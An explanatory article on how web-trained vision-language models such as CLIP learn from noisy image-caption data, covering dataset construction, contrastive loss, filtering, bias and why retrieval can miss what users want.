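# Why vision-language models trained on noisy web data can miss what users want

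## What are web-trained vision-language models, and what are they trained on?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that connects pictures with words. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them, and hundreds of similar models have followed. These models are now used in image search, content moderation, recommendation engines and programs that draw a picture from a written request, as Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos note in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026). Because people have put pictures of nearly everything on the web, such models can recognise or find almost any subject, but this doesn't guarantee that the person who asked for a picture will like the result.

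Suppose someone furnishing a living room types "sofa" into an image search that runs on such a model. The top result is a slightly blurred photograph from a shop's catalogue, showing a grey sofa against a white background with a watermark across the cushions. The picture matches the word, but the person would scroll past it. The search could also return something worse, such as a sofa with a half-naked person on it, because that matches the word too.

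A user's stated intent is what their words explicitly ask for, such as a sofa. Their implied intent is what they want but don't say, usually because it seems too obvious to type, such as a sharp, decently lit picture with nothing offensive in it. Aesthetics here means how attractive people find an image. Style means its manner, such as watercolour or the flat look of a stock photo, and a user may state it ("a sofa in watercolour") or leave it unstated. Responsibility covers sexual and violent content, private information, and demeaning or lopsided depictions of groups of people. People rarely disagree about whether a picture contains a sofa, but they do disagree about all these other qualities, especially beauty.

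### How the models match words to pictures

CLIP is a dual encoder, which means that it consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for texts. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The individual numbers mean little to a human reader. What counts is the direction of the whole list, if one pictures it as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows line up. For an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$,

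$$\text{sim}(x,t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a toy model with only two numbers per embedding, the sofa photograph might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the text "a sofa" might have (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the text "a tractor" has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8), its similarity to the photograph is 0. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained both networks together to raise the similarity for true pairs and lower it for all other pairings in a batch, a method known as contrastive training.

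Users can use match scores to sort images into categories the model was not trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. Sarridis and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to put each category name into a sentence such as "a photo of a sofa", embed all the sentences, and assign the image to the one with the highest similarity. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier attempt.

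Image retrieval uses the same calculation, but the user supplies one text and the system ranks a collection of images by their similarity to it. Schuhmann and colleagues searched their own dataset this way. For "An armchair that looks like an apple", the first result was an image captioned "Green Apple Chair". For "pink photo of Tokyo", it was one captioned "pink, japan, aesthetic image".

An image generator produces a new picture instead of finding an existing one. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into embeddings, which guide a second network as it produces the image. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one use of CLIP's embeddings and cites Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, as an example. Search and generation systems therefore share some components as well as data. Chat systems that accept images also often reuse the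 image encoder from a contrastively trained model such as CLIP.

### How OpenAI and LAION assembled their data

Datasets with careful human captions were too small for OpenAI's purpose. The main ones in 2021, MS-COCO and Visual Genome, had roughly 100,000 training photos each. YFCC100M, a collection from the photo site Flickr, had 100 million photos, but many had camera file names such as 20160716_113957.JPG for titles. Radford and colleagues kept only the photos with titles or descriptions in natural English, which left 15 million.

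So they built their own dataset, starting from a list of about 500,000 search queries: every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, pairs of words that appear together much more often than chance would predict, the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, and any terms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, that were not already on the list. They then searched public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of the queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each query, which yielded 400 million pairs. The cap keeps very common words from swamping rare ones. The average is only 800 pairs per query, so most queries must have fallen far short of the cap. This procedure balances the subjects of the pictures, but no step in the published description selects for how good they look.

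OpenAI released the trained CLIP models but not their training data. LAION, a non-profit research group, set out to build a similar public dataset, and its pipeline is the best documented. The raw material came from Common Crawl, which has archived public web pages since 2008 and whose 2022 snapshots each held around 3 billion pages. Schuhmann and colleagues searched the code of these pages for images with alt-text, the text that a web page attaches to an image. Web authors write alt-text for purposes other than training models, such as letting screen readers describe images to blind users and helping search engines index a page without analysing the picture.

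A language detector sorted the texts into English, other languages and no clear language. About 300 small rented machines then downloaded the images, and a first filter removed texts of fewer than 5 characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, and anything that looked malicious, oversized or redundant. Next, the team used a small version of CLIP (and a multilingual variant for other languages) to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text. They deleted English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, out of a maximum of 1. This step removed around 90% of the original 50 billion candidates.

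The filtered dataset, LAION-5B, contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The text is in English for 2.32 billion pairs and in more than 100 other languages for 2.26 billion. The other 1.27 billion have no clear language, often because the text is just the name of a product or place.

The CLIP-score cut removes pairs whose text CLIP scores as a poor fit for the picture. The blurred catalogue photo with the alt-text "grey sofa" should pass, while a beautiful photograph of the same sofa with the alt-text "our new autumn collection" may well fail. Schuhmann and colleagues concede that a dataset selected by CLIP takes on CLIP's flaws and biases.

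The dataset's creators tagged pornographic and otherwise inappropriate images rather than removing them, so that researchers could study them and users could decide what to exclude. Their detector flagged 3% of the images, about 175 million, as unsafe for work. They tried to remove illegal images but warned that automated filters let harmful material through. They recommended the dataset for academic research only.

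### What is wrong with the captions

Engineers call a caption noisy when it describes its picture badly or not at all. Some of this noise is text left over from web software. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes ALIGN, a Google model trained on 1.8 billion image-caption pairs, and shows a random sample of them. The sample includes a good caption, "motorcycle front wheel", but also "file london barge race 2 jpg" and "thumbnail for version as of 21". These pairs had already passed a light filter, which removed any text shared by more than ten images, such as "alt_img" and "1920x1080", and any text with rare words or an extreme length, such as "image_tid 25&id mggqpuwe-qdpd&cache 0&lan_code 0".

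A second kind of noise is harder to filter because the caption is true. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) examines DataComp-1B, an open dataset already filtered from 12.8 billion image-text pairs to about 1.3 billion. One of its pictures, of race cars throwing up dust on a dirt track, has the caption "Eldora Speedway (OH) 6/8", which is fine for someone who was at the race but leaves out the cars, the dirt and the dust. *Squeeze Out Tokens from Sample for Finer-Grained Data Governance* (2025) suggests that people often post images to share an experience, so their captions add to the picture instead of describing it. Its example is a photo of a stupa, a Buddhist monument, with a caption about a team. Captions can also give too much detail. In *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the alt-text of a concert photo gives the singer's name, the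 festival, the exact date and the town, most of which no viewer could work out from the image.

The captions still have some value. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4V rate 10,000 DataComp-1B captions from 1 to 5 for fluency and fit to the image, and the average was 3.71. That average reflects only one model's ratings, and the dataset had already been heavily filtered, so raw web captions are presumably worse. The captions averaged about ten words, which leaves little room to describe light, mood or composition.

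Much of the text exists to sell things. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that a single image server of the shop platform Shopify supplies about 6% of LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Pinterest, Amazon and eBay are also among the largest sources, and "for sale" and "T-Shirt" are among the most frequent phrases. Alt-text can also be spam, such as a jumble of keywords meant for search engines. This commercial origin partly explains the grey sofa, since people who sell sofas have strong reasons to photograph and label them. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) compared random samples from a later LAION release with a filtered subset. The comparison was by eye, but consistent with the Shopify count, it found fewer product images after filtering, along with less scribbled or tiny lettering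 and more attractive pictures.

Many of the captions and images are duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion English captions, about 54%, exactly match another caption. The most frequent, "Front Cover", appears around a million times. Webster and colleagues compared compressed CLIP embeddings and identified roughly 700 million duplicate images, about a third of the set, with an estimated precision of 91%.

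Image generators can reproduce pictures that are duplicated in their training data. One much-copied picture of Sylvester Stallone was in the English subset despite its German caption, "Rambo 5 und Rocky Spin-Off - Sylvester Stallone gibt Updates". When Webster's team gave Stable Diffusion that caption as a prompt, it reproduced the training image from every random starting point they used.

Private information got in as well. Elazar's team estimated that the English captions contain some 636,000 email addresses.

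### The datasets of 2025 and 2026

By 2026, researchers could choose from many models but fewer datasets. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models and traced them to 24 training sets, ranging from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. The table lists some of the main sets and Google's much larger WebLI-100B, which Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025).

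| Dataset | Image-text pairs | Source and selection | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP dataset | 400 million | Public internet sources, found through 500,000 queries | Radford and colleagues |
| DataComp-1B | about 1.3 billion | Filtered from 12.8 billion web pairs | Li and colleagues |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 2.5 billion | Common Crawl, balanced by subject | Sarridis and colleagues |
| DFN-5B | 5 billion | Web crawls, filtered by a network trained to score pairs | Sarridis and colleagues |
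| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | Common Crawl alt-text, cut by CLIP score | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| WebLI | 10 billion | Google's web crawl in 109 languages | Sarridis and colleagues |
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion | Alt-text and page titles, without a quality filter | Wang and colleagues |

Google trained its SigLIP models, the main alternatives to CLIP, on WebLI. For the version with 100 billion image-text pairs, Wang and colleagues removed only harmful images and personal information. They also made a 5-billion-pair version by keeping the English pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

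Developers of recent image generators tend to mix data sources. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of web, licensed and synthetic image-caption pairs. The developers used a model to write new captions in Chinese and English, and filtered out corrupted images, badly mismatched captions and unsafe content.

Outsiders can inspect only some of this training data. OpenAI never released the CLIP dataset, so MetaCLIP's curators had to design theirs to imitate its properties without access to it. WebLI is also private. Schuhmann and colleagues complained in 2022 that for most later models, including ALIGN, neither the data nor the models themselves had been released. A year later, Elazar and colleagues wrote that OpenAI and Google were disclosing little about even the sources and size of the training data for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, respectively.

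The counts of duplicates, shop pictures and stray email addresses therefore come from LAION, and applying them to the private datasets is a guess. Comparing the performance of models trained on each dataset gives an indirect check. A CLIP model that LAION's team trained on 400 million of its own image-text pairs scored 62.9% on ImageNet, while OpenAI's model of the same design scored 63.3%. The gap grew to 2.8 points with a larger design, and even similar scores would be weak evidence that the datasets have similar contents.

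## How do noisy captions produce a capable model?

CLIP and similar models learned from captions such as "thumbnail for version as of 21", yet the larger ones pick the right ImageNet category about three times in four. This is partly because the training task requires very little from any single caption. The other reason is that many caption errors are random and mostly cancel out over hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, although systematic errors remain however much data the model is trained on.

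### The contrastive loss

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write each image's caption word by word. Web captions vary so much that their exact words are very hard to predict. The network learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that only predicted which words the caption contained, in any order. The team then replaced word prediction with matching each image in a batch to its text, which made learning another four times more efficient. Matching also works better with poor captions. Nobody could write "Eldora Speedway (OH) 6/8" from the picture alone, but the caption fits a photo of race cars better than a photo of a sofa.

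For a batch of $N$ pairs, the model computes $s_{ij}$, the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, for all $N \times N$ combinations. The loss, which is the number that training tries to lower, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction turns the scores of image $i$ into probabilities over all the texts in the batch, and the second turns the scores of text $i$ into probabilities over all the images. The loss is symmetric because it weights both directions equally.

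The temperature $\tau$ is a small number that stretches the differences between scores. The loss wouldn't work without it, because cosine similarities only run from −1 to 1. In a CLIP batch of 32,768 pairs, even if the true text scored 1 and every other text scored −1, the true text would get a probability of only about 0.02% without the stretching. Radford's team started $\tau$ at the equivalent of 0.07 and let training adjust it, but never allowed it to multiply the scores by more than 100. In a test version of Google's ALIGN, Jia and colleagues found that $\tau$ settled at about 1/64. At that value, a text that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes about 600 times as probable.

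A batch of three pairs shows the calculation. Suppose a shop's website supplies a photo of a lamp with the caption "our new autumn collection", and the model currently gives these similarities:

| | "grey sofa" | "red tractor" | "our new autumn collection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa photo | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tractor photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lamp photo | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With $\tau$ = 0.1, the sofa photo's scores become 3, 1 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so "grey sofa" gets a probability of 20.1 / 25.5 = 0.79, and the loss for this row is −log 0.79 = 0.24. The tractor photo has the same probability and loss for its true caption. The lamp photo's scores are 2, 1 and 2, so its true caption gets a probability of only 0.42, and the loss is 0.86.

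If we read down the columns instead, the true images get probabilities of 0.67, 0.79 and 0.58, with losses of 0.41, 0.24 and 0.55. The average of all six losses is 0.42. A model that gave all three options equal probability would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

Training then changes both networks slightly to lower the loss. The lamp has the largest loss, so it strongly affects this update, which moves its embedding towards "our new autumn collection" and away from "grey sofa". On its own, this teaches the model a useless association. But if other shops put the same phrase beside coats, candles and curtains, those pairs pull the phrase's embedding in other directions, and it doesn't become tied to any one object.

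### The score that training aims for

Mathematicians have worked out which scores would make the loss as low as possible. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates the result for the symmetric loss. For an image $x$ and a text $t$, the ideal score, after division by the temperature, is

$$\log \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} + \text{constant}$$

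Here $p(x,t)$ is the probability of drawing this image together with this text from the training data, and $p(x)$ and $p(t)$ are the probabilities of drawing each one regardless of its partner. The product $p(x)\,p(t)$ is how often the two would appear together if someone shuffled all the captions. The ratio measures how many times more often the image and the text occur together than they would by chance. If "grey sofa" accompanies one image in 10,000 overall, but one in 100 of the images that look like a certain photo, the ratio for that photo is 100. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information.

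The ratio above can be derived from a guessing game. Someone mixes real pairs with an equal number of shuffled ones, draws one at random and asks whether it is real. The best possible estimate of the odds that it is real is the pair's frequency among the real pairs divided by its frequency among the shuffled ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same ratio for this yes-or-no task and for the version in which the model picks the true partner from a batch.

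The derivation also shows why the loss should train the model both to pick texts for images and to pick images for texts. A model trained only to pick texts for images can add any number to all of one image's scores without changing which text it picks. In a search, where images compete for one text, that image would then be scored too high or too low on every query. Training the model to pick images for texts as well prevents this, because the scores can then shift only by a single constant shared by all pairs.

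Dividing by $p(t)$ stops a caption like "Front Cover" from scoring highly with every image just because it is common. For a given query, $p(t)$ is the same for all images, so the ideal model ranks images by how likely web authors were to write the query beside each one, and an image's beauty affects its rank only if it changes what they write.

### Why random errors do limited harm

Suppose that a share $e$ of the images lose their captions and receive others drawn at random from the same dataset. The chance of drawing a particular image-text pair becomes

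$$(1-e)\,p(x,t) + e\,p(x)\,p(t)$$

because the untouched pairs keep their old pattern and the reassigned ones follow pure chance. Dividing by $p(x)\,p(t)$ shows what happens to the ratio $r$ inside the logarithm:

$$r \;\rightarrow\; (1-e)\,r + e$$

With 30% of captions reassigned at random, a ratio of 100 becomes 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 = 70.3. A ratio of 10 becomes 7.3, a ratio of 1 stays at 1, and a ratio of 0.1 rises to 0.37. The contrast between good and bad matches shrinks, but their order stays the same because a random caption is equally likely to be paired with any image. This would be true even if 90% of the captions were random, when ratios of 100 and 10 would become 10.9 and 1.9.

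This argument assumes that the reassignment leaves the overall frequency of every image and every text unchanged. Some web noise breaks that assumption without changing the ratios. If 30% of captions turn into meaningless file names, and this happens equally to all kinds of images, then "grey sofa" becomes 30% rarer beside sofas and 30% rarer overall. Its ratio stays the same, and the only loss is the wasted pairs. But if amateur photographers leave camera file names in place more often than shops do, the noise is no longer random, and the ratios of amateur photos fall for every real query.

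The calculation also assumes unlimited data. If a rare object appears in only five pairs and two have the wrong caption, nothing averages out.

Finally, the encoders must be flexible enough to represent the ideal scores, and real ones aren't. The ideal scores form a huge grid with a row for each image and a column for each text. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of the theory, reports that embeddings of $d$ numbers cannot reproduce this grid exactly if its rank, the number of independent patterns in it, exceeds $d$ + 1. Real models therefore have to compress the grid, which can make them less accurate. When Jia and colleagues shortened ALIGN's embeddings from 640 numbers to 80, the share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first fell from 37.5% to 29.3% on the human-captioned photos of MS-COCO.

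### Why systematic errors stay

The argument fails when the error depends on what is in the picture. Suppose web authors who would otherwise write "doctor" write "nurse" 30% of the time when the doctor is a woman, and never when the doctor is a man. The ratio for "doctor" is then 30% lower for photos of women doctors than for equally clear photos of men. Ten times more data from the same authors would only make the model's estimate of that gap more precise. The ideal model reproduces the gap because it is a real regularity in the captions, and the loss does not distinguish facts about the world from habits of the people who describe it.

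Ordinary captioning habits have the same effect, because people rarely mention what seems obvious. If nobody labels catalogue photos as "watermarked", captions do little to help the model connect that word with the marks.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that more data doesn't remove such patterns. They trained Google's SigLIP models on all 100 billion pairs in WebLI-100B and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. They had each model choose between the labels "Male" and "Female" for random images from ImageNet. The largest model preferred "Male" for 86.8% of the images after training on 1 billion pairs, 85.0% after 10 billion and 86.6% after 100 billion. In a second test, the models chose between job titles such as "secretary" and "manager" for photos of men and women. The associations between gender and occupation were no weaker with 100 billion pairs than with 10 billion.

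The first test doesn't identify the cause of the preference. It could come from stereotyped captions, from the web showing more men, or from writers using "female" only when they want to stress it. All three causes are systematic, though, and a hundredfold increase in data left the result almost unchanged. Jia's team had already warned in 2021 that models like ALIGN might need more balanced data to avoid reinforcing stereotypes from the web.

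### Testing scale against noise

ALIGN was an early test of whether quantity could make up for poor captions. Google already had Conceptual Captions, a heavily cleaned set of about 3 million image-text pairs from the web. Jia and colleagues used the same collection method but skipped most of the cleaning, and got 1.8 billion pairs. The full model reached 76.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on more carefully selected data.

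The two models in that comparison differ in many ways, so a smaller experiment isolates the trade-off better. The team trained the same design on the 3 million cleaned pairs and on random samples of ALIGN's noisy data. The first two results are the share of MS-COCO queries for which the right item came first. The last is the share of ImageNet images whose closest neighbour, according to the image encoder, belonged to the right category.

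| Training data | Right text for an image | Right image for a text | ImageNet neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9% | 15.5% | 48.7% |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1% | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8% | 11.9% | 47.9% |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8% | 17.5% | 51.4% |

Noise cut retrieval scores by more than half when the noisy and clean datasets were the same size, but four times as much noisy data was enough to overtake the clean set. Since noisy pairs cost almost nothing to collect and clean ones are expensive, this result is a strong practical case for scale. It doesn't show that noise is harmless, because nobody had a billion clean pairs to compare.

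The benefit of more data also depended on model size. For the larger of two designs, training on all of ALIGN's data instead of a tenth of it raised the share of images matched with the right text from 52.0% to 55.4%. A much smaller design gained only 0.7 points, from 36.7% to 37.4%. This fits the requirement for flexible encoders, because a small network has too little capacity to benefit much from more data.

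### What filtering adds

If random noise mainly wastes training effort, removing it should still help when the amount of training is fixed. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, set up a competition to test this. Entrants all get the same training code and computing budget and compete to choose the best data, whereas most machine-learning contests fix the data and compare models. The organisers collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, removed material that their detectors flagged as unsafe, and scored each resulting CLIP model on 38 classification and retrieval tests. Entrants could choose from four scales, the largest of which took 81 hours per run on 512 graphics processors.

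At that scale, every model saw 12.8 billion examples during training. A model trained on the whole pool saw each pair once, while a model trained on a quarter of it saw each pair four times. The main results were:

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, no filtering | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION's rule: English text and a CLIP score above 0.28 | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
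| Top 25% by CLIP score | 3.2 billion | 76.8% | 63.7% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and images similar to ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

Even with no quality filter, the model came within about three points of OpenAI's CLIP, which scores 75.5% with the same design and computing budget. This is roughly what the calculation for random noise predicts. Keeping the quarter of the data with the highest CLIP scores added 4.5 points on ImageNet but only 1.6 to the average of all the tests. The best filter kept images that resembled ImageNet's own training photos, which partly explains the model's 79.2% on ImageNet, but it also raised the overall average.

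Results from the second-largest scale help explain why discarding data works. Training on the full pool of 1.28 billion pairs gave 45.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and training on a random tenth of it gave 42.6%. Because randomly discarding 90% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, a filter can remove many good pairs without much harm, as long as it removes more bad ones. This has a limit, since accuracy fell to 13.5% with a random 1% of the pool.

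Some of the improvement credited to cleaner captions must come from matching the language of the test, because ImageNet's category names are in English. Keeping only pairs with English text raised accuracy at this scale from 45.9% to 50.0%, and Gadre and colleagues found that filtering by CLIP score also favours English captions. Keeping the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score still gave 57.8%, well above the English filter alone.

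All 38 tests measure whether a model recognises content. A classification test checks whether the model can tell that a picture shows a sofa, for example. A retrieval test on MS-COCO counts a success when the model returns the one photo that a person wrote the caption for. The grey catalogue picture with a watermark and a beautiful photograph of the same sofa would score the same in a classification test. Neither kind of test measures which picture a user would prefer, so a filter could raise every score in the table while making search results no more pleasing, or even less pleasing.

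### Larger corpora, learned filters and rebalancing

In 2025, Wang's team tested how much more data alone could improve accuracy. Every model trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so a model with the 1-billion-pair dataset went through it 100 times, while a model with the full 100-billion-pair dataset went through it once. The largest model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.4% with 1 billion pairs to 74.4% with 10 billion and 75.1% with 100 billion. Across the standard benchmarks, the increase from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference. These scores are lower than DataComp's best partly because the data covered many languages and the team applied no quality filter.

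The team also fitted curves to estimate the largest model's error with unlimited computing power. They predicted that it would still misclassify 23.3% of ImageNet images after training on the 100-billion-pair dataset, compared with the 24.9% they measured. More training on the same kind of web data would therefore reduce the error on this test only slightly.

Training on more data still improved results on rare subjects. In one test, Dollar Street, the model sees a few examples and then has to work out where photos of household objects from around the world were taken. A mid-sized model got 35.9% right when trained on 10 billion pairs and 41.7% when trained on 100 billion, using the same amount of computation. The assumption of unlimited data matters most for rare subjects. A common object like a sofa has more than enough captions in 10 billion pairs for the errors to average out, but a ritual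 dance from a small region may not.

The same project tried two filters that each kept 5 billion pairs. One used CLIP scores, and the other was a more elaborate model that the team trained on web data to sort pairs into matching and mismatched. The CLIP-filtered set did best on the standard Western benchmarks, but both filtered sets did worse than unfiltered English data on tests of cultural diversity.

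Rebalancing changes the proportions of the data instead of judging each image-caption pair. Wang's team used web pages' language labels to find text in seven under-represented languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, which together made up 0.8% of the data. They raised each language to 1%. Retrieval in those languages improved markedly, while performance in the common languages dropped slightly. OpenAI's cap on pairs per query similarly rebalanced subjects. Both methods give rare material enough examples for its errors to average out, though neither corrects a wrong caption.

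### Unlearning mismatched pairs after training

Filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a large model is expensive. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead tried to repair a finished model in *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust*. "Noisy correspondence" is their term for wrong links between images and texts. A false positive is a pair that doesn't belong together, such as a sofa photo with a caption about a tractor. A false negative is an image and a text from different pairs that fit each other anyway, which the contrastive loss pushes apart. False negatives are common in large batches. Given how often the caption "Front Cover" occurs in LAION's English data, a random batch of 32,768 pairs would contain about 14 copies of it, and for each book the loss would treat the other 13 copies as wrong.

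The method first identifies suspicious pairs by averaging the two probabilities from the contrastive loss for every pair in a batch. It marks a fixed percentage of pairs, those with the lowest averages, for forgetting. In the batch of three above, the sofa pair would score 0.73, the tractor pair 0.79 and the lamp pair 0.50, so the lamp pair would be marked first.

Training the model only to lower the score of a bad image-caption pair gives it no target to move towards, and can damage what it has already learned. Han's team therefore learned an opposite for each caption. They added a few adjustable vectors to the text and trained them until the resulting embedding was far from the original caption and its image but still fit the other images in the batch. The model can then move the embedding of an image in a bad pair towards the opposite of its caption.

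The last step sets new targets for the whole batch with optimal transport, a mathematical method for spreading a fixed amount of weight over possible matches so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. A suspicious pair gets no weight of its own. A good pair keeps its link, but other captions that fit the image can receive a share of the weight, which deals with the false negatives. The team then trained the model on these softer targets for eight more passes through the data.

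Treating both false positives (mismatched pairs) and false negatives raised the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model trained on the 3 million Conceptual Captions pairs from 16.0% to 20.0%. Treating only the false positives gave 19.2%, and treating only the false negatives gave 17.7%, so mismatched pairs lowered accuracy more. Pushing bad pairs apart, a simpler approach, reached 16.7%, and SoftCLIP, which trains a more noise-tolerant model from scratch, reached 18.9%. Across datasets and model designs, treating both kinds of error raised accuracy by 2.8 to 4.1 points.

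The size of the gain is a little puzzling. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 3% of the pairs in this dataset are mismatched. If the true share is close to that and the errors are random, a ratio of 100 would only shrink to 97. Errors average out less well in a small dataset, which could explain some of the difference. The extra training may also have helped. The main comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a model trained for longer on the same pairs. The largest dataset in these experiments had about 15 million pairs, and a model trained on billions may have much less to gain.

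The method also relies on the model's own scores to decide which captions are wrong. This works when a photo of a sofa is captioned "tractor". But if the model has learned to associate women in white coats with the word "nurse", a photo of a woman doctor captioned "nurse" will score well, and the method will keep the wrong caption.

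## Why can the closest match to a query be the wrong image?

Even a search model that had learned the ideal score perfectly could rank a watermarked catalogue photo above a beautiful picture of the same sofa for the query "sofa", because the score reflects how often people on the web write the query beside each kind of image. Shops label their product photos "sofa", but someone posting a styled living room on a decorating blog is more likely to write "cosy corner" or the designer's name.

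As an invented example, suppose that 8% of the photos that look like the catalogue picture have the caption "sofa", but only 1% of those that look like the styled interior. If $p(t \mid x)$ stands for this share, the gap between the two ideal scores is

$$\text{sim}(x_1,t) - \text{sim}(x_2,t) = \tau \log\frac{p(t \mid x_1)}{p(t \mid x_2)} = 0.01 \times \log\frac{0.08}{0.01} \approx 0.02$$

The natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08. Multiplying it by 0.01, the lowest temperature OpenAI allowed for CLIP, gives the plain photo a lead of about 0.02 in cosine similarity. Even this tiny lead is enough to rank it higher, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. A real model only approximates the ideal, so it may rank any particular pair of photos in the opposite order. But in a collection with thousands of sofas, plain photos will tend to fill the top results.

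Typing "beautiful sofa" helps if web authors write "beautiful" more often beside beautiful pictures, but sellers write it beside almost anything. If sharp, well-lit photos of sofas get the caption "sofa" more often than murky ones, the model will also rank them higher, even if it hasn't learned what makes a good photo.

When an unattractive picture ranks first, the model may be unable to detect what makes another picture better. It may also detect the difference but not reflect it in the query's score, or the user may not have asked for a better picture. A more careful query may help in the last two cases, but it can't recover a detail that the image encoder has lost.

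### Details that the encoder misses

The smaller CLIP models shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which can hide blur and grain. In *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, Wang, Chan and Loy (2022) compared CLIP's photo quality scores with human ratings from KonIQ-10k, a set of photos with realistic camera faults. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. One version of CLIP reached 0.38 with its normal input. The correlation rose to 0.70 when they removed the component that tied the network to a fixed image size and gave it the photos at full size.

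Some attributes are missing from embeddings because people rarely write about them. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tested whether a simple formula could sort images by an attribute using only their embeddings. For the sideways tilt of a person's head, the formula's ranking had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking when the embeddings came from a common CLIP model, and 0.51 when they came from DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. The photos clearly show the tilt, but CLIP's embeddings barely record it, at least in a form such a formula can use.

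Small differences in composition and colour are also hard to detect. In *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 10,028 series of near-identical images, such as burst photos, different crops of one picture, and images generated from one prompt. Ten trained annotators compared each pair, and the team discarded pairs with no clear preference. Nine existing aesthetic models picked the better image only 54% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the type of image, compared with 50% for guessing. A CLIP image encoder that the team trained on these comparisons and a standard set of rated photos reached 71% to 78%. Models can therefore learn some of the missing detail, but training a model to recognise what a picture shows does little to teach it to distinguish two crops of the same sofa.

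### Quality that the embedding contains but the query doesn't use

In most searches the candidates differ far more than two crops do, and CLIP's embeddings contain a good deal of information about the images' quality. A toy model with two numbers per embedding shows how a search can still ignore that information. The first number represents how clearly the image shows a sofa, and the second how attractive the image is. The plain photo has the embedding (1, 0) and the styled interior has (0.8, 0.6), so both embeddings have length 1. The query "sofa" is (1, 0), so the plain photo scores 1 and the styled interior scores 0.8. Ranking by the second number alone would reverse the order, but the query gives that number a weight of zero.

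Real embeddings have no single number for attractiveness, but researchers can look for a direction that serves the same purpose. They take images with human ratings and fit a weight for each number in the embedding, so that the weighted sum predicts the rating. This method, called a linear readout, leaves the model unchanged. Sonthalia's team fitted readouts on KonIQ-10k and on AVA, a much larger set of photos that people rated for beauty. They also tried to reproduce the ranking from text, as a search engine would, using either one prompt or the difference between two opposite prompts. The table gives each method's rank correlation with human ratings, and the readout figures are averages over CLIP models.

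| Ranking method | AVA (beauty) | KonIQ-10k (technical quality) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 500 single prompts | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Best of 100 pairs of opposite prompts | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Linear readout fitted to human ratings | 0.72 | 0.82 |

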